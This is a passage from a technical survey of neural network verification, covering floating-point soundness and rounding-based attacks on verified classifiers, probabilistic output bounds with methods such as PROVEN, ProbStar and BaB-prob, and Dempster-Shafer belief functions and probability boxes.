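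Outward rounding produces a sound interval for the exact value in either order of addition. If the verifier adds from left to right, it gets [16,777,216, 16,777,218] for the first sum and [0, 2] for the final result, which contains both possible outputs. If it adds the large terms first, it gets [1, 1], which correctly bounds the exact network's output but excludes the 0 returned by a program that adds from left to right.

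Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that interval arithmetic with outward rounding bounds the deployed program's output if it uses the same precision and order of operations as that program. There is no such guarantee when these are unknown. The order often depends on the hardware, software library and batch size, and it can change between runs. Fixed rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always produce the most extreme result.

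### Verified networks that misbehave

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point error to make ordinary trained networks misclassify images despite a verifier's proof of robustness. They darkened an image until MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, could only just prove that small changes would not alter its class. They used the verifier to find a version of the image within the allowed changes that had almost the smallest classification margin. They then changed its pixels at random by about 0.0000002 at a time until the running network misclassified it.

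The tests covered 64 images and five ways of computing convolutions, for a total of 320 cases. The attack succeeded in 82 of them, including 32 that used a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors. CROWN was harder to attack because its bounds are loose, which leaves a safety margin. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones.

An attacker who can also design the network has much more freedom. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron that never activates in exact arithmetic but comes arbitrarily close to doing so. CROWN proved the neuron inactive, but rounding activated it in all five implementations tested. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploited rounding inside the verifier's optimiser.

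Szász and colleagues instead used sums like the one above as hidden switches in an MNIST classifier. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, one such network classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. All ten verifier configurations they tested caught this network, but all of them, even DeepZ, which rounds outwards, missed two other switches. One detects the numerical precision, and the other adds 512 ones to 2⁵³ and then subtracts 2⁵³. The second switch did not trigger in any of the eight environments they tested, although some orders of addition would trigger it.

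The danger therefore depends on who supplies the network. In an ordinary network, the successful attacks needed a margin close to zero, at most 0.0003 in Jia and Rinard's tests. Requiring a larger margin would have stopped these attacks, but it gives no guarantee. Someone who designs the network can scale its scores so that a rounding error looks like a large margin.

### Bounding the error from quantisation

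Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks as one solution. These use integers of limited size, and adding integers in any order gives the same sum as long as nothing overflows. But quantisation changes the network, so we also need a bound on how much its output can differ from the original's.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* computes such a bound by passing one zonotope through each network and subtracting the results. In the quantised network, each hidden neuron rounds its input to the nearest integer and then limits it to the range from 0 to a maximum C. Treating these steps separately would add two noise symbols per neuron. The method covers both with one sloping strip and one new symbol, and chooses the narrowest strip that contains the staircase-shaped function. For an input x between -3 and 3 and C of at least 3, the output is

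0.545·x + 0.682 + 0.955·ε_new.

The ordinary ReLU step for the same range is 0.5·x + 0.75 + 0.75·ε_new. The coefficient on ε_new must be larger for the staircase because the strip has to cover its corners.

A second version adds constraints that keep each output between its smallest and largest possible integers, then solves linear programs for the final range. Tests on ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits compared both versions with the symbolic mode of QEBVerif, an earlier tool that uses linear bounds to track the difference between the two networks. The table gives the average width of the error bounds.

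| Input radius | Zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.074 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 0.102 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |
| Average time | 0.002 s | 0.38 s | 0.56 s |

Constrained zonotopes gave the tightest bounds for narrow inputs, especially with 6 bits. At a radius of 0.074, however, both zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between bit widths, so they mostly reflect the wide input set rather than the quantisation. This is probably because the two zonotopes have separate noise symbols, which cannot cancel. Sharing the input symbols barely changed the average width, which suggests that the separate ReLU errors contribute most of the excess. Differential zonotopes avoid this by tracking the difference through every layer.

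### Certificates and directed rounding

Proof-producing verifiers aim to make proofs as easy to check as counterexamples. The earlier proof that y1 ≤ 2 in the example network needs only one split, on the sign of x1 - x2, and a few linear inequalities. A certificate can list the split and the multiplier for each inequality. A short program can then check the proof with exact fractions, without relying on the solver that found it.

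Omri Isac and colleagues published a proof-producing verifier in 2022. Zhou and colleagues point out that proof-producing methods are each tied to a particular verifier and cannot check most other tools. The organisers of VNN-COMP want to require proofs eventually.

A certificate of this kind still describes the network in exact arithmetic. To cover the deployed program, the verifier must also account for that program's rounding. Interval libraries with directed rounding can do this if they follow the program's precision and order of operations. This is easiest when both are fixed. Switching to a faster convolution method or a new chip can invalidate the result. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that developers state which implementations their proofs cover. PyRAT's developers, for instance, claim floating-point soundness for runs on a CPU, while their competition entry used a machine with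 a GPU.

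## Guaranteed probabilities for known input distributions, 2018 to 2026

ACAS Xu property 2 fails on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues checked, but that result doesn't show how often each network fails. If we know the distribution of the inputs, we can try to calculate the probability of an unsafe output. Approximations can be fast and accurate. For example, *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (Diamzon and Venturi, 2025) replaces each activation with a straight line through its value at the mean input. This gives a formula for the output distribution but no guaranteed bounds. Since 2018, researchers have used certified output bounds to obtain guaranteed lower and upper bounds on this probability.

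### Adding up cells

The basic scheme cuts the input space into cells that overlap only at their edges. A verifier bounds the output on each cell and labels the cell safe if every output is safe, unsafe if every output is unsafe, and undecided otherwise. Then

Σ P(safe cells) ≤ P(safe output) ≤ 1 - Σ P(unsafe cells).

The gap between the two bounds is the total probability of the undecided cells. Boxes are convenient cells because, if the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its intervals. Correlated normal inputs can be written as Au + μ, where the entries of u are independent standard normal variables. Adding this affine map to the front of the network makes u the new input.

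If both inputs of the example network are independent and uniform, the exact probability of an unsafe output, defined as y1 ≤ -1, is 0.109. Cutting the range of x1 into four intervals of length 1 and the range of x2 into four of length 0.5 gives 16 cells, each with probability 1/16. Linear bounds with suitable slopes show that 14 cells are safe and that the cell with x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ 0.5 is unsafe, apart from edges and corners, which have probability zero. The cell with x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [0.5, 1] is undecided, so the probability of an unsafe output lies between 0.0625 and 0.125.

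If we cut the undecided cell into quarters, linear bounds show that one quarter is unsafe, which raises the lower bound to 0.078. The boundary between safe and unsafe inputs crosses two of the other quarters. The last quarter, with x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [0.5, 0.75], is entirely unsafe, but the upper bound on y1 there is -0.83, which is too loose to prove it. Smaller cells reduce the undecided probability from both causes, but the number of cells needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

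### PROVEN: linear bounds without cells

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, avoided cutting the input space. Methods such as CROWN already provide two linear functions L and U with L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ U(x) throughout the input box, where g is the margin between the correct class and another class. For a random input X in the box,

P(L(X) > 0) ≤ P(g(X) > 0) ≤ P(U(X) > 0).

The outer probabilities involve only weighted sums of the inputs, so they are much easier to calculate or bound than the middle one. In the example network, linear bounds with slope 0.5 give -x2 - 1.5 ≤ y1 ≤ -x2 + 1.5 over the whole rectangle. The probability that y1 ≤ -1 is therefore at least P(x2 ≥ 2.5) = 0 and at most P(x2 ≥ -0.5) = 0.75. These bounds are sound but much looser than those from 16 cells.

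PROVEN works better for images, because many small independent changes rarely all push the margin the same way. Suppose each input varies independently and symmetrically by at most ε, and L has weights w and value m > 0 at the centre. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded variables, gives

P(L(X) ≤ 0) ≤ exp(-m²/(2ε²·Σw_j²)).

Guaranteeing a positive margin with probability 99.99% requires m to be at least 4.3·ε·√(Σw_j²). A worst-case proof requires m to exceed ε·Σ|w_j|, which is 28·ε·√(Σw_j²) for 784 weights of equal size.

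The measured gains were smaller than this comparison suggests. On an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified radius rose from 0.0316 in the worst case to 0.0556 with a required probability of 99.99%, an increase of 76%. The increase was 34% with four layers and 11% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% raised the two-layer network's radius only to 0.0582. L must hold over the whole box, so it loosens as the box widens, and this limits the radius more than the required probability does.

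For normally distributed inputs, PROVEN's result is an approximation. L and U are guaranteed to bound the margin only inside the box, and a normal variable can fall outside any box. Weng and colleagues set the box radius to at least three standard deviations, which covers at least 99.7% of the values of a single input. But if 784 independent pixels each have a standard deviation of exactly a third of the radius, all of them stay inside the box only 12% of the time. A guaranteed lower bound would have to subtract the probability that the input falls outside the box.

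### Splitting the inputs

FairSquare, a 2017 tool for checking the fairness of decision programs, added up the probabilities of boxes it found with a slow logic solver. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, instead used CROWN and branch and bound. Their algorithm repeatedly takes the undecided boxes with the highest probability, bounds the output on each, and halves those it still cannot decide. It uses quick IBP estimates to choose which input to split.

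Both probability bounds are valid no matter when the algorithm stops. Boetius and colleagues also proved that the bounds converge to the true probability if outputs exactly on the safety boundary have probability zero. The proof does not cover the splitting rule used in their experiments, but it covers a variant that regularly splits the longest side and performed about as well. The guarantees assume exact arithmetic, because the implementation does not account for rounding in the probability calculations.

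The method works with any distribution that has a formula for the probability of a box, including many discrete distributions and Bayesian networks, which describe how variables depend on each other. It does not need to cut off unbounded inputs, because it can leave an infinite box undecided and keep splitting it.

Boetius and colleagues applied the method to ACAS Xu property 2 with inputs distributed uniformly over the property's input set. The table shows their bounds on the probability of a violation, along with the exact values from an earlier tool, ProVe_SLR.

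| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) |
| 4-9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) |
| 5-8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |

All three networks violate the property, but network 5-8 does so about 15 times as often as network 4-9. The new method ran on an older desktop computer without a graphics processor, while ProVe_SLR's times were measured on more powerful hardware.

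The algorithm can also combine probability bounds to check fairness. A common test requires the rate of positive decisions for a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for an advantaged group. The algorithm bounds the probabilities involved, uses interval arithmetic to bound the ratio, and refines the boxes until the bounds show whether the ratio is above or below 0.8. On networks that predict income from census data, it finished within 30 minutes for up to seven input variables but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight.

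Even for uniform inputs, computing the exact probability is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. By contrast, finding a counterexample only requires finding one solution.

### Splitting on neuron signs

In 2023, Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues published ProbStar, which adds a probability distribution to star sets. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar as a star set whose parameters α have a normal distribution. The probability of a ProbStar is P(Cα ≤ d), the probability that α satisfies the star set's inequalities. The tool StarV (Tran, Choi and colleagues) offers ordinary star sets for yes-or-no verification and ProbStars for probabilities.

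ProbStar splits at every unstable ReLU, so its stars together form the exact reachable set. Each star's constraints describe the inputs that lead to it, and adding the condition for an unsafe output selects the unsafe inputs. In the example network, the inputs with y1 ≤ -1 form two pieces. For uniform inputs, the piece with x1 ≥ x2 and x2 ≥ 0.5 has probability 0.078, and the piece with x1 < x2 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1 has probability 0.031. Their sum, 0.109, is the exact probability that y1 ≤ -1, with no undecided cells.

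With many inputs, the pieces are polytopes whose probabilities under a normal distribution generally have no simple formula, so ProbStar estimates them numerically, although its set propagation is exact in real arithmetic. Dropping low-probability branches saves time, and the result becomes an interval that accounts for the probability of the dropped branches. The method works only for ReLU networks.

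*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neuron signs only where needed. For each branch, it computes linear bounds on the output and on the neurons whose signs define the branch. One polytope contains the inputs for which the output's lower bound is positive and every sign condition holds even in the worst case, so it contains only safe inputs of that branch. A second polytope, built from the opposite bounds, contains all of the branch's safe inputs. The probabilities of these polytopes bound the branch's contribution to the total probability of safety from below and above. The algorithm then splits the branch with the largest gap between the two bounds. When a branch has no unstable neurons left, its bounds are equal, so the search ends after finitely many splits.

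These proofs assume exact polytope probabilities, but the experiments estimate each one from 100,000 random samples. Wang and Tsiotras calculate a statistical confidence for each verdict, using the estimated probabilities in place of the unknown true ones. This confidence exceeded 99.99% in over 99.5% of the successful cases. The verdicts are therefore statistical, and running the network directly on random inputs can provide the same kind of confidence. Splitting would give a stronger guarantee only if the polytope probabilities were computed with guaranteed bounds.

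The tests checked whether an output condition holds with probability at least 95% under normally distributed noise, truncated to its 99.7% region. The table gives the share of cases decided within two minutes. The BaB-prob figures are for the better of two splitting rules.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Text classification | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
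| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, medium networks | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Input splitting was best on ACAS Xu, while BaB-prob did better on all the benchmarks with more inputs. PROVEN, which never splits, also beat input splitting on CIFAR-100. With input splitting, a box adds to the lower bound only once every point in it is proved safe, whereas PROVEN can count the safe part of a box immediately.

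### Choosing better cuts

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) returns to input boxes but uses a regression tree to choose where to cut them, since halving a box ignores where the safety boundary lies. The method runs the network on random points in an undecided box, favours points whose outputs lie near the boundary, and fits the tree to them. The tree predicts a value by repeatedly comparing one input with a threshold, so it divides the box into smaller boxes. CROWN then checks each smaller box, and the method continues with the most probable undecided one.

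The samples affect only the positions of the cuts, so a poor sample can slow the search but cannot make CROWN certify an unsafe box as safe. The method assumes normally distributed inputs and starts from a box containing more than 99.999% of their probability. It treats everything outside this box as undecided, which slightly widens the bounds but keeps them sound.

The table compares the method with ProbStar on five of the nine ACAS Xu networks tested. It lists bounds on the probability of a safe output and running times with parallel computing.

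| Network | Regression trees | Width | Time | ProbStar | Width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | [0.9847, 1.0000] | 0.015 | 47 s | [0.9337, 0.9972] | 0.063 | 316 s |
| 2-9 | [0.9540, 0.9999] | 0.046 | 249 s | [0.8796, 0.9997] | 0.120 | 747 s |
| 3-1 | [0.9233, 0.9721] | 0.049 | 190 s | [0.9139, 0.9695] | 0.056 | 274 s |
| 3-7 | [0.9236, 0.9999] | 0.076 | 386 s | [0.9116, 0.9977] | 0.086 | 465 s |
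| 5-3 | [0.9734, 1.0000] | 0.027 | 81 s | [0.9540, 1.0000] | 0.046 | 145 s |

The new method gave a narrower interval than ProbStar on all nine networks. The improvement came entirely from the lower bound, because ProbStar's upper bound was always as good or better. The interval was narrowest on network 1-6, but Li and colleagues also used that network to tune their settings, so the other eight are a fairer test. The new method ran on a graphics processor, which ProbStar cannot use. Without parallel computing, the new method took 124 seconds on network 1-6 and ProbStar took 2,840 seconds.

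A simple branch-and-bound baseline, which always halved the longest side, did not finish within two hours on any network. Boetius and colleagues used a better splitting rule, so this result does not show how their method would have performed. Li and colleagues call their test "property 2", but they define an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, whereas the original property concerns the highest score. Their probabilities therefore cannot be compared with the violation rates above.

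The intervals were much wider for a network that controls a simulated rocket landing. The network has nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Property 1 requires it to correct a tilt to the right, and property 2 requires it to correct a tilt to the left. These times are for runs without parallel computing.

| Network and property | Width, regression trees | Time | Width, ProbStar | Time |
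|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, property 1 | 0.651 | 172 s | 0.715 | 418 s |
| 0, property 2 | 0.263 | 85 s | 0.832 | 598 s |
| 1, property 1 | 0.230 | 71 s | 0.554 | 438 s |
| 1, property 2 | 0.079 | 23 s | 0.357 | 320 s |

In the first case, the method leaves 65% of the probability undecided. In theory it can make this share as small as desired, but in the experiments it stopped once no undecided box had a probability above a threshold, here 0.001. At least 650 boxes were therefore still undecided. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case.

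Because CROWN also handles other activations, the method works on tanh networks, which ProbStar cannot analyse. On nine tanh versions of the ACAS Xu networks, it gave intervals between 0.014 and 0.078 wide in 1 to 22 minutes. The simple baseline, with a 30-minute limit, gave intervals between 0.016 and 0.232 wide.

### One exact distribution

All these methods except PROVEN's Hoeffding bound require the user to supply one exact input distribution. The Hoeffding bound holds for any independent inputs that vary symmetrically within known limits. ProbStar and the regression-tree method require the distribution to be normal, and most of BaB-prob's tests also use normal noise. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) requires only the mean and covariance of the input, but in Wang and Tsiotras's tests, its method ran out of memory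 or time on everything larger than toy networks.

A narrow probability interval can therefore be far from the real probability if the assumed input distribution is wrong. In the example network, y2 ≥ 2 exactly when x1 ≥ 1, which has probability 25% if x1 is uniform on [-2, 2]. If x1 is instead normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2/3, it still falls in [-2, 2] 99.7% of the time, but the probability that y2 ≥ 2 drops to 6.7%. Cutting the input space into smaller cells would tighten the interval around the probability for the chosen distribution, but it would not help determine which distribution is right.

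## Belief functions and probability boxes, 1967 to 2016

A belief function assigns probabilities to sets of values and leaves open how each set's probability is spread within it, so an analyst doesn't have to choose one exact input distribution. Arthur Dempster published the mathematics in 1967 as a theory of upper and lower probabilities, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book.

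### Probability on sets

A mass function m gives positive probabilities to finitely many non-empty sets, called focal elements. The focal elements may overlap, and their masses sum to one. For an event S, the belief and the plausibility are

Bel(S) = the sum of m(A) over all focal elements A that lie inside S,

Pl(S) = the sum of m(A) over all focal elements A that meet S.

Belief never exceeds plausibility, because a focal element inside S also intersects S. A focal element that does not intersect S lies inside the complement of S, so Pl(S) = 1 - Bel(not S).

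In *A Verified MATLAB Toolbox for the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Auer, Luther and colleagues give the example of an expert's estimate about a robot failure, with mass 1/3 on [1, 3], 1/6 on [1.5, 6] and 1/2 on [5, 15]. The first interval lies entirely below 4, the second partly below and the third entirely above, so the probability of a value below 4 is between 1/3 and 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

We can also think of a belief function as a random set. In *Quantification of Prediction Uncertainty using Random Fuzzy Sets*, Denœux (2026) describes evidence with several possible interpretations, each with a known probability. Under each interpretation, we know only that the unknown quantity lies in a certain set. Belief in a set S is the probability that the random set lies inside S, and plausibility is the probability that it intersects S.

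Plain sets and ordinary distributions are the two extreme cases. If a single focal element has all the mass, we know only that the value lies in that set. Any event that covers only part of the set then has belief 0 and plausibility 1. If every focal element is a single point, belief and plausibility are equal and give an ordinary probability distribution.

We carry a belief function through a function f by replacing each focal element A with its image f(A) and keeping its mass. Using a larger set that contains f(A) is also sound, because enlarging a focal element can only lower beliefs and raise plausibilities. A method that encloses the outputs for an input set can therefore also give guaranteed bounds on probabilities.

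If the computed output set is too small, the probability bounds can be wrong. Chavarri, He and colleagues approximate the smallest and largest outputs by sampling in *Quantification of various types of uncertainty in biological computational models* (2026), which gives only an inner estimate of the output range. Auer and colleagues found that an older toolbox gave wrong results for sin(x²) when it evaluated the function only at the endpoints of each interval. On [0, 2], for example, the endpoints give 0 and -0.76, but the function reaches 1 in between.

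### Which interpretation a guarantee needs

For a guaranteed probability bound, the true distribution P must satisfy

Bel(S) ≤ P(S) ≤ Pl(S)

for every event S. The belief function then represents a family of distributions, which contains every way of spreading each focal element's mass inside it.

Not everyone accepts this interpretation. Shafer presented belief as the support evidence gives a conclusion, and Philippe Smets later developed a version that does not assume an underlying probability distribution. Cuzzolin (2024) reports in *Reasoning with random sets* that Dempster and Shafer both lamented the continuing disagreement over how to interpret the theory. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* notes that different theories can process the same representation differently.

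Dempster's rule, the original method for combining two belief functions, intersects each focal element of one with each focal element of the other and multiplies their masses. It then discards any empty intersections and rescales the remaining masses to sum to one.

Suppose x1 is uniform on [-2, 2], and two analysts correctly report that x1 ≥ 0 with probability at least 0.5. Each puts mass 0.5 on [0, 2] and 0.5 on [-2, 2]. Three of the four intersections are [0, 2], so Dempster's rule raises the belief that x1 ≥ 0 to 0.75, although the true probability is 0.5. Independent evidence can strengthen the case that a particular value is positive, but a second correct report about frequencies does not change them. For guaranteed bounds, we should keep the tighter of the two analysts' bounds for each event. The toolbox by Auer and colleagues includes Dempster's rule with outward rounding, which accounts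 for rounding errors but does not solve this problem.

### Probability boxes

If all the focal elements are intervals, the mass function is an interval Dempster-Shafer structure, or DSI. A closely related description uses the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability P(X ≤ x) for every x. A probability box, or p-box, consists of two such functions L and U with

L(x) ≤ P(X ≤ x) ≤ U(x) for every x.

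Every DSI has a p-box. L(x) is the total mass of the intervals that end at or below x, and U(x) is the total mass of those that start at or below x.

The sensor in the earlier example has a normal error with standard deviation 1 and a mean somewhere in [0, 1]. Its CDF is highest if the mean is 0 and lowest if the mean is 1, so these two curves form the p-box. To convert the p-box into a DSI, we divide the probability scale from 0 to 1 into four equal parts. Each part gives one focal interval, which starts where the upper curve reaches the bottom of that part and ends where the lower curve reaches the top.

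| Part of the probability scale | Focal interval | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | (-∞, 0.33] | 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | [-0.67, 1] | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | [0, 1.67] | 0.25 |
| 0.75 to 1 | [0.67, ∞) | 0.25 |

This is sound because, for any distribution in the p-box, the value at each probability level lies between the two curves. For levels between 0.25 and 0.5, for example, the value must lie in [-0.67, 1]. As with PROVEN's boxes, a program that cuts off the infinite tails must account for the probability they contain.

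We found earlier that the probability of an error above 2 is between 2.3% and 15.9%. The four intervals give wider bounds of 0 and 25%, because the last one includes values on both sides of 2. With 100 intervals, the bounds are 2% and 16%.

A finer division does not remove the extra distributions that the p-box allows. A normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean in [0, 1] puts at most 16% of its probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The p-box for these distributions allows up to 52%, because it bounds the CDF but does not require a normal shape.

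*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) describes how to obtain p-boxes from different kinds of information. When only some features of a distribution are known, classical inequalities can provide the bounds. If an error has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 but an unknown shape, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality shows that the error exceeds 2 with probability at most 20%. A p-box can also be built from measurements as a confidence band around the CDF of the data. The band contains the true CDF only with the chosen level of confidence, so results computed from it depend on that level too.

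### Nested sets and the information a p-box loses

Ferson and colleagues note that DSIs and p-boxes can always be converted into each other, but the conversion is not one-to-one. Several DSIs can have the same p-box, so converting a DSI into a p-box can lose information.

Suppose a manufacturer guarantees that a sensor's error is always within 3 of zero, within 2 at least 95% of the time, and within 1 at least half the time. This gives mass 0.5 to [-1, 1], 0.45 to [-2, 2] and 0.05 to [-3, 3]. Focal elements like these, each contained in the next, are called nested or consonant. *Computing with generalized p-boxes* connects them with possibility distributions, which we can read as confidence bounds on nested sets. With nested focal elements, the plausibility of an event is the plausibility of its most plausible point.

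The p-box limits the two tails separately. It allows up to 5% of errors below -2 and up to 5% above 2, so it guarantees only that at least 90% are within 2 of zero. It also allows up to 50% below -1 and up to 50% above 1, so it gives no guarantee for errors within 1 of zero. The p-box preserves the exact bounds for one-sided events such as X ≤ 2, but it can weaken those for two-sided events.

### Adding two uncertain variables

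The result of adding two uncertain variables depends on how they are related. Ferson and Siegrist observe in *Verified computation with probabilities* that analysts often assume independence for mathematical convenience rather than on empirical grounds. *Probabilistic arithmetic. I* (Downs and Williamson, 1990) describes numerical methods for adding independent variables and for bounding the result when the dependence is unknown.

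Take x1 + x2, the input to the second hidden neuron of the example network. Let x1 have mass 0.5 on each of [-2, 0] and [0, 2], and let x2 have mass 0.5 on each of [-1, 0] and [0, 1]. If the variables are independent, we add each pair of intervals and multiply their masses. This gives four intervals, each with mass 0.25:

| | x2 in [-1, 0] | x2 in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| x1 in [-2, 0] | [-3, 0] | [-2, 1] |
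| x1 in [0, 2] | [-1, 2] | [0, 3] |

Only [0, 3] contains values above 2, so the probability that x1 + x2 > 2 is at most 0.25. Every value in that interval is at least 0, so the probability that x1 + x2 ≥ 0 is at least 0.25.

If we don't know the dependence, we no longer know the four masses. We know only that each row and each column of the table has total mass 0.5. The Fréchet bounds limit the probability that two events A and B both happen:

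max(0, P(A) + P(B) - 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The mass of [0, 3] can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.5. The probability that x1 + x2 > 2 is now at most 0.5, and the probability that x1 + x2 ≥ 0 has no positive lower bound.

The same reasoning gives a p-box for any sum X + Y. If X ≤ x and Y ≤ z - x, then X + Y ≤ z. Conversely, X + Y ≤ z requires at least one of X ≤ x and Y ≤ z - x. For every x, therefore,

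L_X(x) + L_Y(z - x) - 1 ≤ P(X + Y ≤ z) ≤ U_X(x) + U_Y(z - x).

We choose x separately for each bound to make it as tight as possible, then limit the bounds to [0, 1]. In the example, the p-box corresponds to two focal intervals, [-3, 1] and [-1, 3], with mass 0.5 each. No single relation between x1 and x2 produces every extreme value in this p-box. For instance, x1 + x2 > 2 can have probability 0.5 only if [0, 3] has mass 0.5, but x1 + x2 ≥ 0 can have probability 0 only if [0, 3] has mass 0.

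For other operations, a linear program can set the masses of the pairs, subject to the known totals. It finds the lower CDF at z by minimising the total mass of the result intervals that end at or below z, and the upper CDF by maximising the total mass of those that start at or below z. Bouissou, Goubault and colleagues used this approach in *A generalization of p-boxes to affine arithmetic* (2011) and found that it took a great deal of computation.

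*Dependence in probabilistic modeling Dempster-Shafer theory and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) collects methods for cases where the dependence between variables is partly known. A copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one, can express this partial knowledge. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) combines copulas and belief functions for neural networks.

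### Limiting the number of focal elements

Adding two independent DSIs with n and m focal elements produces up to nm focal elements. Adding ten independent variables with ten focal elements each can produce 10 billion, so programs have to merge focal elements along the way. A sound merger replaces several intervals with one that contains them all and has their total mass.

The probability bounds can depend on which intervals we merge. In the independent sum above, we can merge [-2, 1] and [-1, 2] into [-2, 2] with mass 0.5. This leaves three focal elements and preserves both probability bounds. If we instead merge [-3, 0] with [-2, 1], and [-1, 2] with [0, 3], we get [-3, 1] and [-1, 3]. These are the intervals we found for unknown dependence, so we lose the benefit of knowing that the inputs are independent.

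Bouissou and colleagues measure the precision of a DSI by its dispersion, the mass-weighted average width of its focal intervals. In the example, the dispersion is 3 before merging, 3.5 after the first merger and 4 after the second. We can use dispersion to compare the overall precision of two results, but a low dispersion does not guarantee tight bounds for every event.

### Probabilistic affine forms

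DSI arithmetic also has the dependency problem. Suppose we calculate 2·x1 as (x1 - x2) + (x1 + x2). The two terms depend on the same inputs, so a sound calculation that stores only their DSIs has to allow for unknown dependence. It then gives a range of [-6, 6], although the true range is [-4, 4].

Bouissou and colleagues addressed this by attaching a DSI to each noise symbol of an affine form. A probabilistic affine form is

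x = c + α1·ε1 + … + αn·εn + β1·η1 + … + βm·ηm.

The symbols ε represent independent inputs. The symbols η represent errors from nonlinear operations and may depend on the other symbols in unknown ways. Every symbol has a DSI on [-1, 1] instead of only the interval [-1, 1].

Linear operations still change only the coefficients. With x1 = 2·ε1, the calculation above gives 4·ε1, because the terms in ε2 cancel. If ε1 has mass 0.5 on each of [-1, 0] and [0, 1], the result has mass 0.5 on each of [-4, 0] and [0, 4]. We find the DSI of a longer form by adding the ε terms using the rule for independent variables, then adding the η terms using the rule for unknown dependence. Leaving these additions until the end saves time and lets more terms cancel first.

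A nonlinear operation adds a new η symbol and calculates its DSI. For example, the earlier affine form of x(1 - x) is 0.125 + 0.125·η, where η = 1 - 2ε² and x = 0.5 + 0.5·ε is now uniform on [0, 1]. If we divide the range of ε into four equal intervals, η has mass 0.5 on each of [-1, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], so the product has mass 0.5 on each of [0, 0.1875] and [0.1875, 0.25]. Because ε determines η, treating them as independent in a later calculation could give unsound bounds.

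The main test was a filter that calculates each output from the previous two outputs and the three most recent inputs. The inputs are independent and uniform on [-1, 1], so the output is a weighted sum of independent variables and its distribution approaches a normal one. After 15 steps, simulated outputs stayed between -3.25 and 3.25, but DSI arithmetic bounded them only between -233,000 and 233,000. The next table compares the two methods with ten focal intervals per input and at most 400 per result.

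| Steps | Dispersion, affine forms | Time | Dispersion, DSI arithmetic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.5 s | 11,185 | 30 s |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.1 s | 18 million | 56 s |
| 100 | 0.49 | 5.7 s | At least 10³² | 205 s |

The filter is linear, which suits affine forms especially well. The advantage was smaller for xy - x, with x uniform on [2, 3] and y uniform on [0.5, 1.5]. With 100 focal intervals per input, the dispersion fell from 1.11 to 0.50, while the time fell only from 183 to 154 seconds.

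*Static Analysis of Programs with Imprecise Probabilistic Inputs* (Adje, Bouissou and colleagues, 2013) extended the method to programs with branches and loops and proved it sound in real arithmetic. Adje and colleagues tested it on another filter, whose inputs were uniform on [-A, A], where A could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2 and could change at each step. The computed p-box contained all the simulated output distributions but was much wider than the range they covered. Part of the extra width arose because the input p-box also allowed many non-uniform distributions. When the simulations included some of these, the computed p-box was about twice as wide as the simulated range.

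Dividing each noise symbol into intervals takes too much computation when there are many symbols. *Uncertainty Propagation using Probabilistic Affine Forms and Concentration of Measure Inequalities* (Bouissou, Goubault and colleagues, 2016) therefore replaces the DSIs with a range for each symbol, bounds on its mean and higher moments, and a record of which symbols depend on each other. It then uses concentration inequalities, such as the Hoeffding inequality used by PROVEN, to bound the probability that a sum lies far from its mean.

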